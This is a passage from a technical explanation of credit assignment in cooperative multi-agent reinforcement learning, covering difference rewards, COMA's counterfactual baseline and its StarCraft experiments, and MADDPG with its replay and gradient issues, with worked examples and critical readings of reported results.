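The number of extra simulations grows with the size of the team. For a one-step task with K agents, *Look Back* (2026) counts 1 + K reward evaluations per episode for difference rewards and 1 + 20K for a COMA baseline calculated with the simulator. With 60 agents, that is 61 and 1,201. More evaluations per episode can still be worthwhile. The paper's own method needs 1 + 3K, and after 10 million evaluations it did better than difference rewards with 8 and 20 agents and was competitive with 60 agents.

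Many real systems cannot be returned to an earlier moment. *Difference rewards policy gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2022) offers one alternative, which is to train a model of the reward and query it instead of running extra simulations. Foerster and colleagues objected to earlier versions of this idea because someone still had to choose the default action, which is hard in many applications, and because the learned reward adds another source of error in an actor-critic method. In Moghaddasi's wildfire simulator, difference rewards from extra simulations trained better teams than a COMA-style critic, which learns its estimates of credit.

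Choosing a default is especially awkward when actions are continuous. A driving agent has no obvious null steering angle, because going straight may cause a crash. COMA's average over all actions is no longer a short sum either. A proposal from July 2026 takes the default from the agent's own past. Huang, in *Self-Evolving Default Action in Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Cooperative Continuous Control*, trains a joint-action critic Q and uses the baseline

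bᵢ = Q(s, (u₋ᵢ, āᵢ))

where āᵢ is an action drawn at random from those the agent has taken before. The critic has already trained on such actions, so its estimates for them should be more reliable than for actions the agent has never tried. The default also shifts as the agent learns. In one test, two of three vehicles mostly drew near-zero steering angles in the first 100 episodes, and slight left turns after 100,000.

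Huang tested the method, called SAFE, on simulated vehicles driving close together towards oncoming obstacles. With three vehicles and two obstacles, SAFE had a collision rate of 6.7%, against 99.3% for COMA and 75.9% for QMIX, a method that combines separate action values into a team value. But the task requires fine steering, and SAFE could steer freely while COMA and QMIX had only five commands, such as "left lane" and "slower". In a fairer comparison, where every method could steer continuously, SAFE still outperformed a fixed default of zero, a version of COMA that averages over sampled actions, and a joint-action critic with no baseline.

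The gain over the critic without a baseline is hard to explain. In the deterministic policy gradient that Huang builds on, the actor follows the slope of the critic's value with respect to the agent's own action. The baseline does not depend on that action, so its slope is zero, and subtracting it should not change the update. Huang also reports that one sampled default works better than an average of 30 or more, although averaging would normally make a baseline less noisy. Each experiment had only three runs, which is too few to credit the learned default with the improvement.

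## COMA: a counterfactual baseline tested in StarCraft

Exact difference rewards can't be computed in the strategy game StarCraft because the game can't return to an earlier moment and replay it. Foerster and colleagues designed COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients) for such cases. COMA trains a joint-action critic on past games to predict the team's return. It uses the critic's predictions for the actions an agent did not take in place of the extra simulations that difference rewards would require.

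### Training the critic

The critic, Q(s, u), estimates the return under the team's current policies, so its update has no maximum over next actions, unlike Q-learning. It learns from what the team went on to do. An *n-step return* adds up the next n rewards and uses the critic's own estimate for everything after them:

G⁽ⁿ⁾ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹ rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿ Q(sₜ₊ₙ, uₜ₊ₙ)

With a small n, most of the target is an estimate that may be badly wrong early in training. With a large n, the target is a sum of many real rewards, each affected by chance. *TD(λ)*, where TD stands for temporal difference, avoids choosing a single n by taking a weighted average of all of them:

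y = (1 − λ) ( G⁽¹⁾ + λ G⁽²⁾ + λ² G⁽³⁾ + … )

At λ = 0 the target is the one-step return, and as λ approaches 1 it approaches the full return. Foerster and colleagues used 0.8, which gives the one-step return a weight of 0.2, the two-step return 0.16, and the first five returns together about two thirds of the total weight. They found the results more sensitive to λ than to any other setting.

Training reduces the squared error (y − Q(s, u))². The estimates inside y come from a *target network*, an older copy of the critic, so that correcting the critic doesn't also shift the target. The algorithm updates this copy every 150 training steps.

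### The counterfactual advantage

Agent i's credit is the critic's value for the joint action that the team took, minus the average value over all the actions that agent i could have chosen:

Aᵢ(s, u) = Q(s, u) − Σ πᵢ(a | hᵢ) Q(s, (u₋ᵢ, a))

The sum runs over agent i's possible actions a, while the teammates' actions u₋ᵢ stay fixed. Suppose an agent can attack, retreat or wait. Given what its teammates did, the critic predicts returns of 8, 5 and 2 for these actions, and the agent's policy chooses them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The baseline is 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.9, so the agent's credit is 2.1 if it attacked, −0.9 if it retreated and −3.9 if it waited.

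As the agent settles on one action, the credit for that action shrinks. If the agent attacks 98% of the time and splits the rest evenly among its other actions, the baseline rises to 7.91 and the credit for attacking falls to 0.09. An agent with a settled policy therefore receives only small updates on most steps.

The formula has the same form as the aristocrat utility, but with predicted returns in place of immediate rewards. COMA holds the teammates' actions fixed only for the current step. From the next step onwards, all agents are assumed to follow their policies, which lets Q include their responses to what agent i just did. A scout that leads its teammates to a resource can therefore earn credit for what they find later, as long as the critic has learned to predict it. Moghaddasi replays simulated wildfires to test whether a trained critic's credit is accurate.

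### An example with one useful agent

In an example one-step task with two agents, the team earns 10 if agent 2 fires and 0 otherwise. Agent 2 fires with probability 0.4, and agent 1's action has no effect. The expected reward is 4, so a critic that estimates only V(s) gives both agents an advantage of 10 − 4 = 6 whenever agent 2 fires. If agent 1 happened to step left at that moment, it becomes more likely to step left in future.

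COMA's critic predicts 10 for every action that agent 1 could have taken while agent 2 fired. Agent 1's baseline is therefore also 10, and its credit is 0. Agent 2's baseline is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, so it receives the full credit of 10 − 4 = 6.

| | Agent 2 fires (40%) | Agent 2 doesn't fire (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 10 | 0 |
| Shared advantage, both agents | +6 | −4 |
| Counterfactual advantage, agent 1 | 0 | 0 |
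| Counterfactual advantage, agent 2 | +6 | −4 |

The shared advantage is correct on average even for agent 1, since 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 4 = 0 whatever agent 1 does. But each trial adds noise with a standard deviation of about 4.9, so agent 1 needs many trials to average it out, whereas COMA's credit for agent 1 has no noise.

A fully converged single-agent critic would also solve this problem. Each of agent 1's actions has a value of 4 when averaged over what agent 2 does, so the average of those values is also 4 and agent 1's credit is again zero. This follows from the identity that Lyu and colleagues proved for converged critics. In this example, COMA therefore improves on shared advantages and raw returns, but not on single-agent action values.

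Before convergence, the joint critic does have an advantage. A single-agent critic has to estimate the value of 4 by averaging 10s and 0s. If agent 2 happened to fire in three of the first five trials in which agent 1 stepped left, the estimate for left would be 6. A joint critic records the two outcomes separately, so it doesn't need to average them.

The two kinds of credit also differ when one agent's best action depends on another's. In the climbing game with random play, COMA's credit to agent 1 for playing left is 17.3 if agent 2 played top, −24.3 if it played centre and −1.7 if it played bottom. A single-agent critic gives −2.9 each time, the average of those three numbers. COMA's credit is more specific but varies more from trial to trial, and on average it still makes agent 1 less likely to play left, the column that contains the 11.

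### One output for each action of one agent

COMA needs the value of every alternative action for every agent at every step. Evaluating a deep network separately for each action could be slow, so the critic has one output for each action available to the agent being evaluated. Its inputs are the global state, the teammates' actions and that agent's local observation.

A single pass through this network gives both parts of the formula. The output for the action the agent took is Q(s, u), and the average of all the outputs, weighted by the agent's policy, is the baseline. Suppose each of five agents can move in four directions, attack any of five enemies, stop, or do nothing. That makes 11 actions each and 11⁵ = 161,051 joint actions, but COMA's critic needs only 11 outputs. All five agents share the same critic, and the algorithm evaluates them in one batch.

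This layout also means that only critic errors that differ between an agent's actions affect its credit. If the critic overestimates all of the agent's actions by 3, the baseline is also 3 too high and the credit does not change.

For continuous actions, Foerster and colleagues suggest averaging over sampled actions or choosing forms for the policy and critic that make the average easy to calculate. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xia and Herrmann, October 2026) extended the baseline to teams with several objectives, such as finishing a task and saving energy, by giving each agent separate credit for each objective.

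### The update loop

All the agents share one policy network. It is recurrent, meaning that it carries a summary of past observations from step to step, and its input includes the agent's identity number so that agents can behave differently. To keep the agents exploring, a fraction ε of the probability is always spread evenly over all actions. It starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.02 over the first 750 training cycles. Each cycle has these steps:

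1. The team plays a batch of 30/n games with its current policy, where n is the number of agents. Three agents play ten games and five agents play six.
2. The algorithm calculates the TD(λ) target y for every time step, using the target network for the estimates.
3. Starting at the end of the games and working backwards, it adjusts the critic once for each time step.
4. It uses the critic to calculate every agent's counterfactual advantage at every step.
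5. It adds up Aᵢ ∇ log πᵢ(uᵢ | hᵢ) over all agents and steps, and changes the policy once in that direction.
6. It discards the games and begins again, since the critic has to evaluate the new policy.

The critic thus gets many small corrections for each change to the policy. This helps it keep up with the policy, because each change makes the critic's values slightly out of date.

### Why the baseline leaves the average update unchanged

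COMA's baseline depends on agent i's own policy, so it isn't obvious that subtracting it is harmless. To see why it is, fix the state, the agents' histories and the teammates' actions. The baseline is then a single number b, the same whichever action agent i takes. Its average contribution to agent i's update, apart from the minus sign, is

Σ πᵢ(a | hᵢ) ∇ log πᵢ(a | hᵢ) b = b Σ ∇ πᵢ(a | hᵢ) = b ∇ Σ πᵢ(a | hᵢ) = b ∇ 1 = 0

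The first step holds because the gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π. The last holds because the probabilities sum to one under any policy. The result is zero for every state and every combination of teammates' actions, so its average over them is also zero. Holding the teammates' actions fixed is valid because the agents choose simultaneously, so agent i's choice does not affect theirs in that step.

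The earlier example for the aristocrat utility, in which an agent's three actions give the team 10, 9 and 2, can serve as a check. Policies of this kind usually keep a score for each action and convert the scores into probabilities. When the agent takes an action, the policy gradient raises that action's score by credit × (1 − p), where p is the action's probability. It lowers every other action's score by credit × that action's own probability. With equal probabilities, the baseline is 7. The score of the best action then changes as follows:

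| Action taken | Change using raw returns | Change using COMA's credit |
|---|---|---|
| The one worth 10 | +6.7 | +2.0 |
| The one worth 9 | −3.0 | −0.7 |
| The one worth 2 | −0.7 | +1.7 |
| Average | +1.0 | +1.0 |

The average is the same in both columns, but the standard deviation falls from 4.1 to 1.2.

This also explains why COMA avoids the self-consistency problem that led Wolpert and Tumer to prefer a fixed default. That problem arises when a learner stores utilities that go out of date as its policy changes. COMA's critic stores the returns, 10, 9 and 2, which don't depend on the agent's policy in this one-step task. If the agent comes to choose the first action 90% of the time and the others 5% each, the baseline becomes 9.55 and the second action's credit becomes −0.55. The changing baseline alters individual updates but not the expected update. Value-based learners can sometimes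 cope with the problem too. Tumer and Wolpert's *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* reports that agents that gave old utilities less weight chose better subsets of faulty devices with the aristocrat utility than with a fixed default.

### What the convergence proof covers

With the baseline out of the way, Foerster and colleagues could reuse a proof for single agents. The sum of the agents' updates is

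Σᵢ ∇ log πᵢ(uᵢ | hᵢ) Q(s, u) = ∇ log ( π₁(u₁ | h₁) × … × πₙ(uₙ | hₙ) ) Q(s, u)

The product in brackets is the probability of the joint action, so this is the ordinary actor-critic update for a single learner that controls the whole team and whose policy must split into separate parts. Such a learner converges to a local maximum of the expected return under certain conditions, including that the critic learns sufficiently faster than the policy and has a mathematical form compatible with it.

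A local maximum can still be a poor one, like the outcome worth 7 in the climbing game. The proof also assumes a critic trained with TD(1), while the experiments used λ = 0.8. A 2024 paper by Lyu and colleagues raised a more basic objection, that the argument holds only if the agents see the full state. In StarCraft they had a very limited view. An agent with a limited view must follow the same policy in all the states it can't tell apart, while a critic that sees the state gives each one a separate value. Averaging those values doesn't always give the correct value for the agent's history, so the update can be biased. The paper's intuitive explanation is that gathering information seems unnecessary when the state is already known.

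### The StarCraft test

In StarCraft, players build armies and fight each other in real time. Foerster and colleagues used only the fighting, called *micromanagement*. They set up four battles between identical teams of three marines, five marines, five wraiths (a type of aircraft), or two dragoons and three zealots. A separate agent controlled each unit on one team, and the game's built-in program controlled the enemy team with reasonable but imperfect hand-written rules.

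Earlier work on these battles mostly used one controller that saw the whole map and could use the game's attack command, which moves a unit into range before firing. Foerster and colleagues limited each unit's view to the firing range of its ranged weapons. Agents could attack only enemies already in range, so they had to move into range themselves. They also couldn't tell dead enemies from distant ones, and often wasted a turn attacking an enemy that was dead or out of range.

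The restricted view made the task harder. With a full view, a hand-coded rule that tells all units to run forward into range and then concentrate their fire on one enemy at a time won 98% of battles between teams of five marines. With the restricted view, it won 66%. In battles between teams of three marines, its win rate fell from 74% to 35%.

Every agent received the same reward, equal to the damage done to the enemy minus half the damage taken, plus 10 for each kill. A win added 200 plus the team's remaining health. Because the reward arrived throughout the battle, it was easier to work out when useful actions had occurred, but the reward didn't show which unit had done the damage.

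The experiment compared COMA with four other actor-critic methods:

- *IAC-V* (independent actor-critic) estimates V from one agent's history alone. The agent's credit is δ, the difference between how the step turned out and what the critic expected.
- *IAC-Q* estimates a value for each of the agent's own actions, again from its history alone, and subtracts their average under the agent's policy.
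- *Central-V* estimates V from the global state and gives all agents the same δ.
- *Central-QV* trains a joint-action critic, Q(s, u), as COMA does, but subtracts a separately learned V(s) instead of the counterfactual baseline.

In the example where only agent 2 matters, exact versions of IAC-V, central-V and central-QV would give agent 1 a credit of +6 when agent 2 fires. Only IAC-Q and COMA would give agent 1 a credit of 0.

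### Results

Foerster and colleagues trained each method 35 times on each map. They paused learning every 100 training cycles to play 200 test battles. The table gives the average percentage of battles won over the final 1,000 test battles, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Map | Hand-coded rule | IAC-V | IAC-Q | Central-V | Central-QV | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 35 | 47 ± 3 | 56 ± 6 | 83 ± 3 | 83 ± 5 | 87 ± 3 |
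| 5 marines | 66 | 63 ± 2 | 58 ± 3 | 67 ± 5 | 71 ± 9 | 81 ± 5 |
| 5 wraiths | 70 | 18 ± 5 | 57 ± 5 | 65 ± 3 | 76 ± 1 | 82 ± 3 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 63 | 27 ± 9 | 19 ± 21 | 36 ± 6 | 39 ± 5 | 47 ± 5 |

COMA had the highest average of the learning methods on all four maps. It also typically reached good policies sooner than central-V and trained more steadily, which Foerster and colleagues attribute to its updates shrinking as a policy settles.

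Going from IAC-V to COMA through central-V and central-QV separates three changes. The table shows how many percentage points each one added:

| Map | Global state (IAC-V to central-V) | Joint actions (central-V to central-QV) | Counterfactual baseline (central-QV to COMA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 36 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 marines | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| 5 wraiths | 47 | 11 | 6 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 9 | 3 | 8 |
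| Average | 24 | 4.5 | 7 |

Adding the global state accounted for about two thirds of COMA's lead over IAC-V. This change involves neither joint actions nor counterfactuals, and the gain from it ranged from 4 points with five marines to 47 with wraiths.

Giving the critic joint actions helped little by itself. It clearly helped only on the wraith map, and it didn't help with three marines. This is probably because central-QV subtracts the same V(s) for every agent, even though its critic takes each agent's action as input, so a unit that fired at nothing still gets credit for its teammates' hits.

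The counterfactual baseline helped on every map, but the evidence is weaker than Foerster and colleagues suggest when they call the comparison with central-QV a strong indicator that the baseline is crucial. The intervals for the two methods overlap on every map except the wraith one. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, so it is better to estimate the uncertainty of the gain itself. Assuming independent trials, the gain is about 4 ± 6 points with three marines, 10 ± 10 with five marines, 6 ± 3 with wraiths and 8 ± 7 with the mixed force. Since all four gains are positive, the baseline is likely to help, though probably modestly.

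### Other differences between the methods

Each of the three steps changes more than one thing. The largest, from IAC-V to central-V, gives the critic the global state but also changes its network and training. The IAC critics share most of their layers with the recurrent policy network, while the central critics are separate networks without memory. The central critics are updated for every time step, so they train more. The global state also includes every agent's health and the time until its weapon can fire again, neither of which appears in the agents' own observations. Some of the gain may come from this extra information, and some from the extra training.

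Moving from central-V to central-QV also changes how the algorithm calculates credit. Central-V uses the reward the team received plus an estimate for the next state. Central-QV subtracts one learned estimate from another, so errors in either directly affect the credit. This noisier calculation could partly hide a gain from joint actions.

The same problem makes the last step harder to interpret. Central-QV learns Q and V separately, so their errors need not match. COMA calculates its baseline from the critic's outputs, so errors shared across those outputs cancel. Some of COMA's gain of 4 to 10 points may therefore come from learning one fewer estimate rather than from better credit for each agent.

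Like COMA, IAC-Q gives each agent its own credit, but its critic doesn't use the global state or the teammates' actions. COMA beat it by 31, 23, 25 and 28 points on the four maps. Central-V also beat IAC-Q on all four. Its critic uses the global state but gives every agent the same credit, so it can't separate the agents' contributions, as IAC-Q's critic could in principle. IAC-Q's results also varied widely on the mixed map, with an interval of ±21 points.

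The experiment can't show whether COMA's critic needs joint actions, because none of the five methods gives the critic the global state and only one agent's action, then subtracts the average over that agent's alternatives as COMA does. In the example with one useful agent, such a method would also give agent 1 a credit of zero after convergence. If it matched COMA in StarCraft, the gain would come from giving each agent its own credit, and the critic wouldn't need joint actions.

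### Against hand-coded and centralised controllers

With the same restricted view, COMA's average win rate beat the hand-coded rule's by 52 percentage points with three marines, 15 with five marines and 12 with wraiths. With dragoons and zealots, the rule won 63% of battles and COMA averaged 47%. The other learning methods also fell well short of the rule there. The settings may partly explain this, since Foerster and colleagues tuned them roughly on the five-marine map and then used them on every map. They also found that exploration, rather than the size of the joint critic, limited the method as teams grew.

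The paper describes COMA as competitive with the best centralised controllers, which saw the whole map and had the easier attack command. The comparison uses COMA's best trained teams rather than its averages. With five marines, the best teams won 95% of battles, against 100% for the published controller GMEZO. With wraiths, they won 98% against GMEZO's 74%, although GMEZO had trained on a larger map. With dragoons and zealots, COMA's best team won 65%, slightly more than the hand-coded rule, and GMEZO won 90%.

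## MADDPG: a joint-action critic for each agent

COMA's average over an agent's possible actions is easy to calculate when there are eleven commands, but not when the action is continuous, such as a force or a steering angle. At about the same time, Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) proposed MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient) for continuous actions in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*. MADDPG also learns joint action values, but it has no counterfactual baseline. It adjusts each agent's policy in the direction that the agent's critic predicts will raise the return.

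### The training loop

Each agent i has two networks. Its policy, μᵢ, turns its current observation oᵢ into one action, such as a force of 0.3 to the left, instead of a set of probabilities over actions. Its critic, Qᵢ(x, u₁, …, uₙ), predicts agent i's return from x, which in the simplest case is the list of all the agents' observations, and from every agent's action.

Training repeats four steps:

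1. Every agent acts on its own observation and adds random noise to the action, because a deterministic policy would otherwise never try anything new.
2. The algorithm stores the step in a *replay buffer*, a memory with room for a million steps. Each record holds all the agents' observations, actions and rewards, and the observations that followed.
3. After every 100 new records, each agent draws a random batch from the buffer and uses it to update its critic and then its policy.
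4. The target networks, which are slow-moving copies of all the critics and policies, move 1% of the way towards the current networks.

The critic learns to predict the target

y = rᵢ + γ Q̄ᵢ(x′, μ̄₁(o₁′), …, μ̄ₙ(oₙ′))

where the bars mark target networks and the primes mark the next step. Training reduces the squared error (y − Qᵢ(x, u₁, …, uₙ))². The actions u₁ to uₙ come from the record, noise included, but the next actions inside y come from the target policies. The critic therefore estimates what agent i would earn if everyone took the recorded actions once and then followed roughly their present policies. Records stay useful long after the agents have changed their behaviour, whereas COMA has to discard its games after each update.

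The policy update is

∇J = E( ∇μᵢ(oᵢ) × ∂Qᵢ(x, u₁, …, uₙ)/∂uᵢ ), with uᵢ = μᵢ(oᵢ)

The first factor is how the action changes with the policy's parameters. The second is the slope of the predicted return with respect to agent i's own action. If the policy chooses a force of 0.3 and the slope there is 4, increasing the force to 0.31 would raise the predicted return by about 0.04, so the update makes the force slightly stronger.

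A slope exists only if the action can change smoothly. For discrete messages, Lowe and colleagues used the Gumbel-Softmax estimator, which replaces the choice among options with a smooth approximation. In *Revisiting the Gumbel-Softmax in MADDPG*, Tilbury, Christianos and Albrecht (2023) note that this estimator is biased. They tried several alternatives because an earlier benchmark study had suggested the bias as a reason for MADDPG's poor results in grid worlds.

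### Separate critics allow conflicting rewards

MADDPG trains each agent's critic on that agent's own reward rᵢ, because agents' rewards can differ. When a predator catches its prey, for example, the predator gains reward and the prey loses it, so one value estimate could not predict both returns. With separate critics, the same method works for teammates, opponents and mixtures of the two.

In a team with a shared reward, the critics all estimate the same quantity, so *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) describes a cooperative version with one shared critic. Separate critics also require a lot of computation, because each one takes in every agent's observation and action. Iqbal and Sha (2018) point out in *Actor-Attention-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the total input grows with the square of the number of agents.

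### Why old experience remains valid

Suppose two robots can move a crate only by pushing together. Robot B pushes 90% of the time early in training, but only 10% of the time later. If robot A records only its own action and whether the crate moved, its pushes succeed about 90% of the time in the old records and 10% in the new ones. If it also records robot B's action, the crate moves when both push in the old and new records alike.

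This is the stationarity argument that Lowe and colleagues give as a primary motivation for MADDPG. Once every agent's action is known, the policies that produced those actions add no information about the next state:

P(s′ | s, u₁, …, uₙ, π₁, …, πₙ) = P(s′ | s, u₁, …, uₙ)

The equation holds for any set of policies, so it still holds after they change. But it requires the full state, and a list of observations may omit part of it. The equation also covers only one step, so the value of a joint action in a longer task still changes as the agents learn. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists non-stationarity among MADDPG's weaknesses, along with outdated replay data and critics that overfit.

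MADDPG accounts for later steps by recalculating y with up-to-date policies, so each critic needs access to the other agents' policies. A simulator can easily provide this access, and Maisonhaute and colleagues note that the agents have it by default in the cooperative navigation experiment. Lowe and colleagues also tested a version in which each agent learns a model of the others' policies from their recorded behaviour. On a communication task, the speaker's model of the listener was fairly inaccurate, but the agents succeeded as often as they did with the true policies.

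### Does the slope assign credit?

Foerster and colleagues wrote, without elaborating, that MADDPG "does not address multi-agent credit assignment". It has no explicit step that compares an agent's action with alternatives, but its policies don't all receive the same signal.

Suppose the critic has learned that the team's return is 3u₁ + 20u₂, with each action between −1 and 1. Agent 2's exploration can change the return by up to 40 points, but the critic's slope with respect to u₁ is always 3, because 20u₂ stays the same when u₁ changes. Subtracting a counterfactual baseline for agent 1 wouldn't change this slope either, because the baseline doesn't depend on u₁. If an agent's action has no effect on the return, its slope is zero, just as its credit is zero in COMA.

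In *Learning Implicit Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2020) argue that credit assignment may not need an explicit formula. If the policies follow the gradient of an accurate joint value and keep exploring, they should learn cooperation that is at least locally optimal. Their method, LICA, uses a similar gradient with a different kind of critic network, and it outperformed earlier methods on StarCraft II battles. LICA also changed how the agents explore, so we can't tell from these results how much of the gain came from implicit credit.

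So MADDPG assigns credit, but only for very small changes in an agent's action. Suppose an agent's predicted return has two peaks, one of 2 at an action of −0.5 and one of 10 at 0.5. The slope at the lower peak is zero, so an agent there stays put, even though switching to 0.5 would raise its predicted return by 8. An agent trained with COMA that happened to try the better action would receive a large positive credit for it. In MADDPG, trying that action improves the critic, but the policy still follows the slope at −0.5.

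The slope also has to be accurate, and training the critic to predict returns doesn't guarantee this. A curve can pass close to every data point and still slope the wrong way at some of them. Like a difference reward, the slope measures the effect of changing only one agent's action at a time, so two drones photographing the same field would both get a slope of zero.

### Proposition 1 and the reward in its proof

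Lowe and colleagues support their case against ordinary policy gradients with a theorem. In it, each of N agents chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the team earns 1 if all the choices match. According to Proposition 1, a gradient estimated from one trial points in the right direction with probability proportional to 0.5ᴺ.

With this reward, however, there is no right direction at the starting point. If θᵢ is agent i's probability of choosing 1, the expected reward is

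J = θ₁θ₂…θN + (1 − θ₁)(1 − θ₂)…(1 − θN)

Raising θᵢ makes the team match on 1 more often and on 0 less often. When every θ is 0.5, the two effects cancel, so the true gradient is zero and has no direction for an estimate to match.

The proof in the appendix uses a different reward, which is 1 if every agent chooses action 1 and 0 otherwise, so each agent should learn to choose 1 more often. With probability 0.5ᴺ, all N agents choose 1 by chance, and the estimated gradient points the right way. In every other trial, the zero reward makes the estimated gradient zero. The estimate therefore never points the wrong way, but it is informative in only one trial in four with two agents and one in 1,024 with ten.

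In this example, the variance of the gradient falls as the number of agents increases, but the average gradient falls faster. The ratio of the average to the standard deviation drops from about 0.58 with two agents to 0.03 with ten. According to the paper's abstract, the difficulty comes from variance that increases with the number of agents, although the fall in this example is stated in the appendix.

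The example therefore shows how hard it is to learn from a rare reward, which is a problem for joint-action critics too. A critic can't learn what happens when everyone chooses 1 until everyone does. Even an exact critic with COMA's baseline would give an agent credit only when all its teammates chose 1. That happens twice as often as everyone choosing 1, but as the team grows, it becomes rare at the same rate. Lowe and colleagues expect a joint-action critic to reduce variance because it removes the uncertainty about what the other agents did, but the proposition doesn't test this.

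### Results in the particle world

Lowe and colleagues ran their experiments in a simple two-dimensional world where agents move among landmarks and can broadcast messages. They used 10 random seeds for tasks with a clear success or failure and 3 for the others. After training, they averaged the results over 1,000 further iterations.

In *cooperative communication*, a speaker knows which of three coloured landmarks is the target but can't move. A listener can move but doesn't know the target. Both receive a reward based on the listener's distance from it. The table shows the results after 25,000 training episodes:

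| Method | Average distance from target | Episodes in which the listener reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 0.133 | 84.0% |
| DDPG | 0.456 | 32.0% |
| DQN | 0.754 | 24.8% |
| TRPO | 1.573 | 20.6% |
| Actor-critic | 2.071 | 17.2% |
| REINFORCE | 3.333 | 13.6% |

The other five are single-agent methods that each agent ran independently. A listener that picked a landmark at random would be right a third of the time, so none of the five did better than guessing. Their listeners typically learned to ignore the speaker and move to the middle of the landmarks. Lowe and colleagues suspect the cause is inconsistent credit, since the speaker is penalised for sending the right message when the listener goes the wrong way.

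DDPG is the fairest comparison because it is the single-agent method that MADDPG extends. MADDPG's critics have two advantages over DDPG's, the other agents' observations and their actions, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. In this task the observations alone could make a large difference. The speaker's observation contains the target landmark's colour, so the listener's critic receives it in MADDPG. In DDPG, the listener's critic can learn which landmark is the target only from the speaker's messages, which start out meaningless. Lowe and colleagues didn't test a critic with everyone's observations but only the listener's action, which would also receive the target's colour. In COMA's StarCraft experiments, giving the critic the global state brought a much larger gain than adding joint actions did.

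The gains were much smaller in *cooperative navigation*, where a team has to cover a set of landmarks without colliding:

| | MADDPG, 3 agents | DDPG, 3 agents | MADDPG, 6 agents | DDPG, 6 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from a landmark | 1.767 | 1.858 | 3.345 | 3.350 |
| Collisions per episode | 0.209 | 0.375 | 1.366 | 1.585 |

With three agents, MADDPG reduced the distance by 5% and collisions by 44%. With six, it reduced collisions by only 14%, and the difference in distance was close to zero. These are averages over three seeds with no error bars, so the six-agent distances are effectively equal.

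In *physical deception*, a team tries to reach a target landmark while keeping it secret from an adversary, which must infer the target from the team's movements. The team's best strategy is to cover every landmark. With two landmarks and a MADDPG adversary, a MADDPG team reached the target in 94.4% of episodes and the adversary in 39.2%. Against the same kind of adversary, a DDPG team reached the target in 68.9% of episodes and the adversary in 59.0%. With four agents and four landmarks, the MADDPG team succeeded in 81.5% of episodes and the DDPG team in 35.7%.

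*Predator-prey* gave less consistent results. Lowe and colleagues emphasise that MADDPG predators caught DDPG prey 16.1 times per episode, while DDPG predators caught MADDPG prey 10.3 times. That comparison changes both sides at once. Keeping the type of prey the same shows how much the predators' training mattered:

| Prey | Catches by MADDPG predators | Catches by DDPG predators |
|---|---|---|
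| DDPG, 30% faster | 16.1 | 9.4 |
| MADDPG, 30% faster | 11.0 | 10.3 |
| DDPG, twice as fast | 0.405 | 0.321 |
| MADDPG, twice as fast | 0.202 | 0.298 |

MADDPG predators did much better than DDPG predators in the first row and slightly better in the second, but worse against the fastest MADDPG prey. With three seeds, only the first gap is large enough to be convincing.

None of these experiments includes a counterfactual baseline, so they can't show whether MADDPG's slopes give better or worse credit than COMA's comparisons.

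### Updating a policy against teammates' old actions

Stored actions are valid training data for the critic, but they can skew MADDPG's policy update. In that update, agent i's action comes from its current policy, while its teammates' actions come from the replay buffer. The critic's gradient therefore indicates how agent i should respond to its teammates' past actions.

Suppose the joint value is 10u₁u₂, so two agents do well when their actions have the same sign. The slope with respect to agent 1's action is 10u₂. If agent 2 has learned to choose 0.8, the slope should be 8. But if agent 2's actions in the buffer average −0.3, the average slope will be −3, and the update will move agent 1's action in the negative direction, away from agent 2's current choice. If episodes in the communication task last 25 steps, as the paper's snapshots suggest, training takes 625,000 steps, so the million-step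 buffer never discards even the oldest actions.

Wei, Wicke and colleagues (2018), in *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning*, identified this as relative overgeneralisation, the problem that leads independent learners away from the payoff of 11 in the climbing game. MADDPG learns joint values but averages over the teammates' past actions when it updates a policy. They tested MADDPG on a one-step game with two peaks, a broad one worth 0 and a narrow one worth 10, and it never found the higher peak in 50 runs. Their method, which starts with a wide search over joint actions and gradually narrows it, found the higher peak in 72% of runs.

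Old actions probably weren't the only cause of that failure. Wei and colleagues note that the gradient points towards the lower peak from almost everywhere in this game, so a policy that follows the gradient would usually end up at that peak even with up-to-date information about its partner.

Iqbal and Sha fixed the replay problem in 2018 by taking every agent's action from its current policy when updating any of them. *Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication* (2020) adopted this fix for all its versions of MADDPG and also corrected outdated messages in the buffer. Peng, Rashid and colleagues (2020), in *FACMAC*, made the same change in a single update for the whole team:

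∇J = E( ∇μ × ∇Q(x, μ₁(o₁), …, μₙ(oₙ)) )

Here μ stands for all the policies together, and the second gradient is with respect to all their actions. Observations still come from the buffer, but the critic takes no old actions as input. In the example above, agent 1 now gets the correct slope of 8.

Peng and colleagues give a second reason for the change. They argue that optimising the joint action, instead of one agent's action at a time, lets a team leave an outcome that no agent would leave on its own. This doesn't follow from the formula. For a smooth critic, the gradient over all actions is the list of each agent's separate slopes, so if every slope is zero, the joint gradient is zero too. The new update differs from the old one in the joint action at which it measures the slopes. Peng and colleagues observe that the two updates are equivalent when the critic is a sum of one value per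 agent. This is because each agent's slope then doesn't depend on its teammates' actions, old or new.

The change can still make a large difference. In one test, two agents each choose a number, and the reward rises along a narrow diagonal path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Moving away from the origin off this path brings a penalty. When an agent learns from its partner's old recorded actions, leaving zero nearly always appears to lower the reward. MADDPG got stuck within 200,000 steps, while MADDPG with the new gradient reliably found the best outcome.

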